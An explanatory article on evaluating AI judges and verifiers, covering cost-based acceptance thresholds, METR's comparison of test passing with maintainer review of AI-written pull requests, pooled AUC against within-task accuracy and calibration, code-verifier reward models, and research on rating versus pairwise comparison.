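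In 13 pilot studies, the boundaries from this method differed from the official ones by up to 8% of the available marks in either direction, with an average difference of −1%. Six of the differences were statistically significant. Benton and colleagues conclude that the method gives plausible boundaries. We cannot tell from the trials whether they are correct, because OCR set the official boundaries using other evidence, which could also be wrong. In autumn 2020, when the usual statistics were unavailable because of the pandemic, OCR used comparisons to help set real boundaries for seven exam papers.

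### A threshold set by costs

Judges often cannot be sure whether an output meets the bar. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $C_{FA}$ the cost of a false acceptance and $C_{FR}$ the cost of a false rejection, each measured relative to making the right decision. Accepting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_{FA}$. Rejecting is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $pC_{FR}$. Accepting is cheaper when

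$$(1-p)\,C_{FA} < p\,C_{FR}.$$

Adding $pC_{FA}$ to both sides gives $C_{FA} < p(C_{FA}+C_{FR})$, and therefore

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+C_{FR}}.$$

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, a judge should accept an output only if $p$, the probability that it is acceptable, exceeds 0.9. The judge should therefore reject an output that has an 80% chance of being acceptable. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.8 from accepting that output and 0.8 from rejecting it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

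Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule and notes that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. It loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent payment and earns 2% by approving a genuine one. These figures imply that the bank should approve a $100 payment only if it is at least 84.5% likely to be genuine, and a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96.2% likely to be. The right threshold for AI outputs can likewise differ from task to task.

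Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose building the same rule into tests of language models. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target $t$. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, which is nine points at a target of 0.9. They argue that without a stated target, no single model will generally be best, because a model that suits cautious users will answer too rarely for others. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a similar problem in training. Methods that use one fixed penalty for errors train the model for a single level of risk tolerance, so it cannot adapt when a user needs more certainty.

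The cost rule requires the probability that an output is acceptable, which comparisons do not provide. Even judges that report probabilities may get them wrong. Elkan discusses naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to rank examples correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to test the classifier on examples whose correct verdicts are known, to find which of its scores corresponds to the probability the rule requires.

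A good threshold can also stop working when the mix of outputs changes. Suppose a judge calibrated on a pool where half the outputs are acceptable gives an output a 0.9 probability of being acceptable, or odds of 9 to 1. If the output came from a pool where only a tenth are acceptable, the odds before looking at it would be nine times lower, so its odds of being acceptable would fall to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. Elkan proves the general formula, which assumes that acceptable outputs have the same features in both pools, as do unacceptable ones.

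### Tests and maintainers as two bars for code

Developers often use automated tests as the requirements for code, but the tests may not match what they want. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that tests AI-written code on real programming tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected valid code. Others checked too little of the requested feature, so they could pass code that was incomplete or wrong. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task, and they named insufficient coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark.

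In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much the verdicts of tests and human reviewers can differ. The researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code), which covered 95 of the issues.

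The maintainers decided whether to accept each pull request or ask for changes, as they would in their normal work, without being told who had written the code. They could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI agents. In the main analysis they reviewed only code that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. A small check supported this shortcut, since maintainers who looked at failing code for 27 issues found valid code for only one.

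To measure how much reviewers' opinions vary, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. This adjustment assumes that reviewers are as likely to reject good AI code as good human code.

After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate for the models' code was about 24 percentage points below its test pass rate, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Even allowing for variation in reviewers' opinions, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. METR found a similar gap when it counted code as acceptable if a maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

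The maintainers also explained their rejections. Some code did not fix the issue or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. These reasons matter because a verdict alone can mislead. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand because they suspected that merge decisions alone do not reliably reflect an agent's ability.

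In METR's study, maintainers' reasons for rejecting code that passed the tests differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing code did not work properly. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

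These five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the gap may differ for the agents of late 2026. METR also warns against treating the gap as a limit on what the agents could do. The agents had one attempt at each issue, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback, and better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study covered part of one benchmark with one agent setup, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test results. This difference shrank to about 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

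METR's study compares two acceptance bars, the tests and the maintainers' judgment, each applied to individual pieces of code. Nobody had to choose the better of two pieces, so the study does not show that a judge who ranks outputs well will be bad at deciding which to accept. METR also does not argue against using benchmarks to compare models.

Changing the bar may still change the order of the models. METR estimated the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a person. Based on the test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first at 50 minutes and GPT-5 second at 39. When maintainers judged the work instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still first at 8 minutes, but GPT-5 fell to 2 minutes, tied for last with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR cautions that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover only a narrow range of lengths.

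## Ordering candidates within a task and separating good from bad across tasks

Once people have marked each output in a sample as acceptable or not, a developer can check a judge's scores against those labels. Three measures are common, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three ways to grade a judge

When the verdicts are pass or fail, *within-task accuracy* uses only pairs in which one candidate is acceptable and the other is not. A tie counts as half, so guessing gives 50%. Tasks whose candidates all pass or all fail have no such pairs, so a judge can reach 100% and still give high scores to every output on a task where none is acceptable.

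*Pooled AUC* drops the restriction to one task. It is the chance that a random acceptable output outscores a random unacceptable one, whichever tasks they come from:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-),$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the acceptable and the unacceptable output. The letters stand for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of acceptable outputs that pass against the share of unacceptable ones that pass, as the cut-off moves from high to low. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. It does not reveal where that cut-off is, because dividing every score by ten leaves the AUC unchanged.

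*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a judge's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. The developer sorts $n$ outputs into bins by score, often ten of them, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its outputs that are acceptable. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acceptable share in } B_m - \text{average score in } B_m\big|.$$

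Suppose 60 outputs have an average score of 0.9 and 75% of them are acceptable, while another 40 have an average score of 0.2 and 20% of them are acceptable. Weighting each group's gap between average score and acceptable share by its share of the outputs gives an error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si and Min, 2022) points out that this measure can encourage a model to give every answer the same middling confidence.

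### Pooled AUC mostly compares outputs for different tasks

Some of the pairs behind a pooled AUC come from one task and the rest from two. If $\lambda$ is the share that come from one task, then

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}.$$

The within-task part is the within-task accuracy, with each task weighted by the number of pairs it supplies. It usually contributes little to the pooled AUC. If there are $m$ tasks with equally many candidates, and half the candidates in each task are acceptable, then $\lambda = 1/m$. With 500 tasks, only 0.2% of the pairs come from the same task, so those pairs contribute at most 0.002 to the pooled AUC.

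Medical statisticians faced the same problem with models that predict patients' risks using data from several hospitals. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argued that when doctors use a model to decide whom to treat at one hospital, the most important measure is how well it separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients within hospitals.

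Many tests of AI judges have only one output per task, so $\lambda$ is zero. As Bulut (2026) notes in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a pooled AUC, however high, cannot by itself show that a score tells good attempts from bad ones at the same problem.

### A perfect ranker with no usable cut-off

Suppose a judge scores one correct and one incorrect output for each of two tasks.

| Task | Score of the correct output | Score of the incorrect output |
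|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Within-task accuracy is 100%. Across both tasks, the judge correctly orders three of the four possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect output, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. It scores the correct output for task B (0.3) below the incorrect output for task A (0.8).

No single cut-off classifies all four outputs correctly. A cut-off of 0.85 rejects the correct output for task B, 0.25 accepts the incorrect output for task A, and 0.5 makes both mistakes. Each task needs its own cut-off, such as 0.85 for task A and 0.25 for task B.

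More tasks can make the pooled figure worse. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with one correct and one incorrect output, and the score offsets between tasks are much larger than the score gaps within them. A correct output then scores higher than an incorrect output from another task only if its own task has the higher offset, which happens half the time. The pooled AUC is 0.505, although the judge ranks the two outputs correctly in every task.

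Real verifiers show part of this pattern. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 of them in three domains and found that they recognised correct answers less often on harder problems. Difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they rejected incorrect answers. A judge that rejects few correct answers to easy questions may therefore reject many correct answers to hard ones.

### A perfectly calibrated judge that cannot choose

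Suppose a system gets 90% of its outputs right on half of the tasks and 10% right on the other half. A second judge scores every output with its task's success rate. With ten outputs from an easy task and ten from a hard one, the counts are as follows.

| | Easy task, score 0.9 | Hard task, score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Incorrect outputs | 1 | 9 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the outputs it scores 0.9 are correct, as are 10% of those it scores 0.1. Pairing each of the ten correct outputs with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. The judge ranks 81 correctly, ties 18 and ranks one incorrectly. Ties count as half, so the pooled AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. But all candidates for a task have the same score, so within-task accuracy is 50%.

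*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this example with success rates of 95% and 5%. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 90% and 10%, as here.

The two judges have opposite strengths.

| | Perfect ranker | Difficulty scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task accuracy | 100% | 50% |
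| Pooled AUC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.45 | 0 |
| Correct picks when keeping one candidate per task | 100% | 50% |
| Right verdicts with the best single cut-off | 75% | 90% |

A developer who chose a best-of-n judge by its AUC or calibration would take the difficulty scorer, which selects at random. Using within-task accuracy to choose a judge for accepting outputs would favor the perfect ranker, which makes more mistakes than the difficulty scorer at any single cut-off. Correcting each task's offset makes the ranker's scores usable for acceptance, but no similar correction can help the difficulty scorer select, because its scores contain no information about which candidate is better.

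### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut measured how high an AUC a score can reach without using the output it rates. The data were 192,315 answers by the language model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each answer by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, usually just one. This score had a pooled AUC of 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 researchers had reported for classifiers that read a model's internal states.

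The same score ranks every within-task pair backwards. Suppose three of four attempts at a problem are correct. Each correct attempt has two correct attempts among the other three, while the incorrect attempt has three, so the incorrect attempt gets the higher score.

Bulut also rebuilt one of those classifiers, which predicts from a model's internal state after only four tokens (word pieces) whether its answer will be correct. Its pooled AUC across 128 mathematics problems was 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect answers to compare, it was 0.496, no better than chance. A follow-up search found an early signal in three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed answers were much shorter than the successful ones.

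Zhou and colleagues found a weak within-task signal in a different kind of score, based on how certain five language models were of each token as they answered mathematics and science questions. When they scored answers by the gap between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, a correct answer outscored an incorrect answer to the same question 58.3% of the time, and an incorrect answer to a different question 80.1% of the time. The pooled AUC was 0.799, close to the second figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Perfect ordering within questions would have raised it by only about 0.004.

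Part of that difference comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well a model's average certainty on each question ranked the questions by the model's success rate. This figure fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

The two kinds of information also appear at different times. Certainty early in an answer indicated how hard the question was, while evidence about whether that answer was correct came mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to generate for a question, and late certainty to weight the answers' votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy while generating 18% as much text as a plain majority vote over 256 answers, which reached 78.7%.

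The best-calibrated confidence score can be the least useful for choosing among answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways to measure a model's confidence in its own answer, across nine models and four sets of questions. They weighted votes among ten answers by confidence and measured how many fewer answers the weighted vote needed than a plain majority vote to reach the same accuracy.

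| How the model gives its confidence | Calibration error | Within-task accuracy | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| States a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of having written the answer | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability it gives to "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The savings rise with within-task accuracy. Ranking the methods by calibration error gives a different order, even though Taubenfeld and colleagues had first rescaled each method's scores to improve calibration.

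### Two code verifiers with the same selection gain

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes two verifiers that were almost equally good at selection but differed in nearly everything else. Without running any tests, each verifier reads the full record of an AI coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and answers YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded. The attempt's score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

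| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from selecting the top-scoring attempt | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| Pooled AUC | higher by 0.095 | lower |
| Expected calibration error | about a third of B's | about three times A's |
| Use as the reward in reinforcement learning | steady improvement | instability, then collapse |

Shum and colleagues also plotted the scores for eight randomly chosen issues with 32 attempts each. Verifier A gave high scores to successful attempts and low scores to failed ones, so one cut-off could serve for all eight. Verifier B's scores for the two groups overlapped. (One sentence in the paper blames verifier A for the misleading rewards, but the figures and the surrounding text show that it was B.)

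Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt. Two verifiers can give the same attempt the top score but score all the others differently. This explains how equal selection gains could occur alongside such different training results, but not which of B's faults made the training results worse.

The training method rules out one suspect. For each issue, Shum and colleagues had the model make 16 attempts and turned each attempt's reward $r_i$ into

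$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Subtracting the mean removes any task offset, so offsets would do no harm here, though they can ruin pooled AUC and calibration error, as they do for the perfect ranker above. Verifier B's harmful mistakes were therefore probably in how it scored attempts at the same issue, such as placing failed attempts above successful ones in the middle of the list. Within-task accuracy over all the attempts would test this more directly than pooled AUC.

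Calibration is not enough for training either. Shum and colleagues argue that a calibrated verifier produces, on average, the same training updates as the true verdicts would. The difficulty scorer is a counterexample because it is perfectly calibrated but gives every attempt at a task the same reward. Subtracting the mean reward then leaves zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing.

The two verifiers also had different training data. Both were trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several agents and datasets, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one dataset and from a different model than the one whose attempts it later scored, with four failures for every success. B may simply have been worse at scoring unfamiliar attempts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that selection gains do not predict success in reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence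 that AUC or calibration does.

Another of their experiments varied only the mix of successes and failures in the training data, keeping the total size fixed. These results are for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the larger of two coding models.

| Successes to failures in training | Pooled AUC | Calibration error | Issues resolved by the top pick of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
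| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

Calibration error more than quadrupled between the first row and the last, while the AUC and the selection results barely changed. This is probably because a verifier trained mostly on failures gives every output a lower probability of success without changing the order much. The verifier with the best selection result had more than twice the calibration error of the one in the first row.

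The final verifier, also called SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 attempts. When it picked the best of Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts, the share of issues resolved rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. Its calibration error was 0.047. A model trained with both the verifier's scores and test results as the reward resolved 54.8% of issues, against 51.8% for one trained with test results alone.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) later used SWE-RM to select among attempts by two newer models. For one model, SWE-RM's picks from eight attempts resolved 61.6% of issues, while perfect picks would have resolved 76.2%. Its picks from only four attempts resolved slightly more (62.2%), although perfect picks would have resolved fewer (73.0%). Attempts tied for the top score about 18% of the time.

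### Good overall agreement, poor choices

In Landesberg's study of best-of-4 selection, GPT-5 acted as the judge and rated answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. The study found the reverse of the SWE-RM result, with moderate agreement overall (a correlation of 0.47) but weak agreement within tasks (0.27). GPT-5 chose the best of the four candidates 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its picks achieved only 21% of the gain that perfect picks would bring.

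To see where the overall agreement came from, Landesberg split every score into the average for its task and the candidate's deviation from that average, which is the only part that affects selection.

| Source of variation | Judge's scores | Reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between tasks | 74% | 81% |
| Differences between candidates for the same task | 26% | 19% |

The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between task averages and the correlation between deviations. The weight on the correlation between deviations is $\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.22$, so the deviations contribute about 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge that could tell equally well which tasks had good answers, but could not tell candidates within a task apart, would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

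The size of the gap depends on the material. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics prompts with 32 answers each. In this set, 70% of the variation in correctness was between answers to the same prompt. The overall and within-task correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30, and selection captured 30% of the possible gain.

Easy comparisons can inflate a judge's scores on every measure. The original data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. With that answer included, the same judge's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain to 67%. A developer therefore has to test a judge on candidates that are as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between in use.

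Landesberg then tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-task correlation | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-task correlation for every judge. It ranked the five judges in the same order as their selection results, while the within-task correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. In this small group, overall agreement was fairly useful for choosing a judge, but it poorly predicted how much a judge's choices would improve on random ones.

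### Why recalibration barely changes selection

Developers usually recalibrate a judge by fitting a curve that converts each score into the average quality of the outputs that received it. The curve must never fall as the score rises. Recalibration can therefore correct a judge that scores too high or too low, and it can merge neighbouring scores into a tie, but it cannot rank a candidate above one that had a higher score.

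Landesberg applied this method to all five judges. On average, their overall correlation rose by about 23%, but the share of the possible gain they captured fell by 0.3 percentage points. A version that also accounted for answer length could reorder candidates. It captured 2.6 points more of the gain, mainly by breaking ties, but agreed less often with the reference about which of two answers was better.

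Ties, which leave the choice between candidates to chance, were a large part of the problem with the original judge. It could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of candidates for the same prompt.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly recovered much of the lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 61%. Both shares of the gain were raised by 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. But when the separate ratings had tied and the reference had a preference, the direct comparisons still agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

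The advantage did not hold in a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared all six possible pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26% of the possible gain with separate ratings and 12% with comparisons. On only 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 80% with separate ratings and 69% with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as much text.

### When to ask for a better judgment

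Landesberg also tested whether a judge's scores can show when to consult a more reliable judge. When a quarter of the prompts could be checked, choosing those where the top two candidates had close scores gave an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for choosing prompts at random and 0.834 for the best possible choice.

The value of a check is the chance that the judge is wrong multiplied by how much quality the mistake would lose. When the gap between the top scores was larger, mistakes were slightly less frequent but tended to cause larger losses of quality, so the two effects roughly cancelled. The top two scores were also tied on 99% of a sample of 500 prompts, so the gap could rarely help decide which prompts to check.

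Asking the judge for a range as well as a score worked better. On the 500 prompts, checking those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the best possible improvement over random checking, compared with 5% for the rule based on close scores. The ranges helped even though they were too narrow. The judge stated them with 95% confidence, but they contained the reference score only 74% of the time.

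## How people and models answer the two questions

People usually find it easier to say which of two outputs is better than to say how good either one is. Comparing is often easier for language models too, although they sometimes make worse choices that way than when they rate each output separately. Comparing is easier partly because it leaves out some considerations, including some that are needed to decide whether an output is good enough.

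### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose the score a rater gives an output is the sum of four parts:

$$R = L + D + B + \varepsilon.$$

Here $L$ is the average quality of the candidates for the task, $D$ is how far this candidate is above or below that average, $B$ is the rater's leniency, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If the same rater scores two candidates, the difference between the scores is

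$$R_1 - R_2 = D_1 - D_2 + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2.$$

Comparing the two candidates cancels the rater's leniency and any other error that affects both equally. A judge who underestimates how hard a problem is may mark both answers too low and still prefer the better one. But the comparison also cancels $L$, and a judge needs $L + D$ to decide whether a candidate meets the bar.

For example, one rater gives two reports 4 and 3 out of 5, and a stricter rater gives them 3 and 2. Both prefer the first report. If the pass mark is 3, the first rater passes both reports and the stricter rater passes only the first. The raters agree on the comparison because it doesn't depend on how strict they are.

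If the same rater scores two outputs separately, subtracting one score from the other removes the rater's leniency just as well as a direct comparison does. But seeing the outputs side by side also reveals differences between them. For example, a reader may not notice that a summary omits an important date until they read another summary that includes it.

### The same experts rating and comparing

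Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people make both absolute and comparative judgments. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, judged 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings and chose the better one or called a tie.

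The experts used the rating scale very differently, even though they had all studied reference paintings that illustrated the score levels. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Some of this spread may come from the paintings, since each panel judged a different genre. Still, if the pass mark were 3, the strictest expert would fail a typical painting and the most lenient would pass it.

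The experts agreed more closely about order, especially when they compared paintings directly. Zhao and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for rankings based on ratings. In the same set of pairs, all five experts agreed on 42.4% when they compared the paintings and 28.7% when the researchers inferred their verdicts from ratings.

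Differences in leniency cannot explain this gap, because turning each expert's ratings into a ranking removes them. The gap probably exists partly because a five-point scale leaves many paintings tied. The experts also made about 12 times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the numbers. The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, and the ratings took about 7.

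The comparisons still did not show how good any painting was. To set the scale, Zhao and colleagues used as anchors three to six paintings that the experts had rated alike for each combination of genre and quality. Two statistical methods for turning comparisons into scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without anchors. Both methods used the same anchors, so their agreement shows that the scale is stable but not that the experts rated the anchors correctly.

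### Seeing one option or two

Psychologists distinguish *joint evaluation*, in which people see several options together, from *separate evaluation*, in which they see one at a time. People's preferences can reverse between the two. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY, for between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. Some students saw two applicants and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average salaries the students were willing to pay.

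| | Applicant with better grades | Applicant with more experience |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average, out of 5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| KY programs written in two years | 10 | 70 |
| Salary when students saw both | $31,200 | $33,200 |
| Salary when students saw only this one | $32,700 | $26,800 |

Students who saw both applicants had only a weak preference for experience, which could have been chance ($p = 0.1$), but the change between the two conditions was clear ($p < 0.001$).

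Hsee explains the reversal by how easy each attribute is to judge without a comparison. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant, but few could tell whether 70 KY programs was a lot. They relied on the grades when they saw one applicant, but when they saw both, they could tell that one had written seven times as many programs as the other.

All the students answered the same absolute question, about salary, so the reversal came from what they saw, not how they had to answer. Suppose the firm hires anyone worth at least $30,000. The experienced applicant passes only when seen next to the other. Giving each output a separate verdict therefore does not make the verdicts independent if the judge can see both. Hsee and colleagues also cite evidence that low-quality products look better in joint evaluation and high-quality products look worse. A judge who sees two poor answers together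 may be too generous to both.

Background information can partly substitute for a second option. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 on the basis of an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave an average rating of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and only 5.8 for a score of 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave average ratings of 3.0 and 8.3. In another experiment, telling people the usual range of an obscure measure of sound quality removed a preference reversal between two CD players. A judge who has to accept or reject outputs one at a time may similarly need examples of good and bad work.

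Joint evaluation sometimes gives a more sensible answer than separate evaluation. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one dinner set valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. But Hsee and colleagues argue that separate evaluation can be better if people will later use the option on its own. A shopper comparing loudspeakers may choose an ugly pair because it sounds slightly better, then never notice the difference in sound at home but see the ugly speakers every day. Similarly, someone who asks an AI system for a report usually receives only one.

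### Ratings that contradict rankings

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for similar conflicts in judgments of AI outputs. People and the language model GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated response had also won the comparison. They report that the ratings and choices conflicted about 60% of the time, but most of those cases involved a tie in one format.

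| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The conflict is more serious when the two formats produce opposite winners. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, this happened in about 34% of those that people judged and 38% of those that GPT-3.5 judged.

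Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Scoring people's ratings against their rankings the same way gives about 63%. Changing the format may therefore have added little to the disagreement between people using the same format.

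People's explanations suggest that the format affected what they noticed. In one case, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but those who rated them separately marked the denser one down heavily for its density and for not following the instructions.

The evaluation format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by a small language model. People then compared the picks with reference answers from another model. Random answers won 33.9% of the time, picks by the ratings-trained model 39.2%, and picks by the rankings-trained model 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the large advantage of training on rankings disappeared, with the rankings-trained model improving on random answers by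 4.3 points and the ratings-trained model by 5.0.

### Models that compare their own solutions

Language models can also check their own work in either format. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write 16 solutions to each programming or mathematics problem and then choose one. In the pointwise version, the model scored each solution from 1 to 10 without seeing the others, and the highest-scoring solution was chosen. In the pairwise version, the model saw two solutions at a time and scored both from 1 to 10.

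The pairwise method counts decisive wins more heavily than narrow ones. If two solutions receive scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, their comparison has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a small minimum. A solution's final rating, $\mu$, is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so the method uses at most 48. It first makes sure that every solution has met several others, then pairs solutions with similar records, as organisers of chess tournaments do.

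Choosing by comparison was more accurate on most of the tests, including these.

| Test | Model | Correct when scored alone | Correct when compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, the model chose among eight solutions. Taking the first one each time would have resolved 26.3% of the issues. On problems from the HMMT mathematics competition, comparing added 10.0 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Extra computation does not explain the advantage. When both methods could make 64 model calls per problem, including those that wrote the solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got about 33% of programming problems right with separate scores and 45% with comparisons.

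Separate scores often failed because too many solutions received the maximum. On one problem, 12 of the 16 solutions scored 10 out of 10, but only 4 were correct. The pointwise method picked one that was too slow for large inputs. Comparing solutions showed that another used a faster algorithm.

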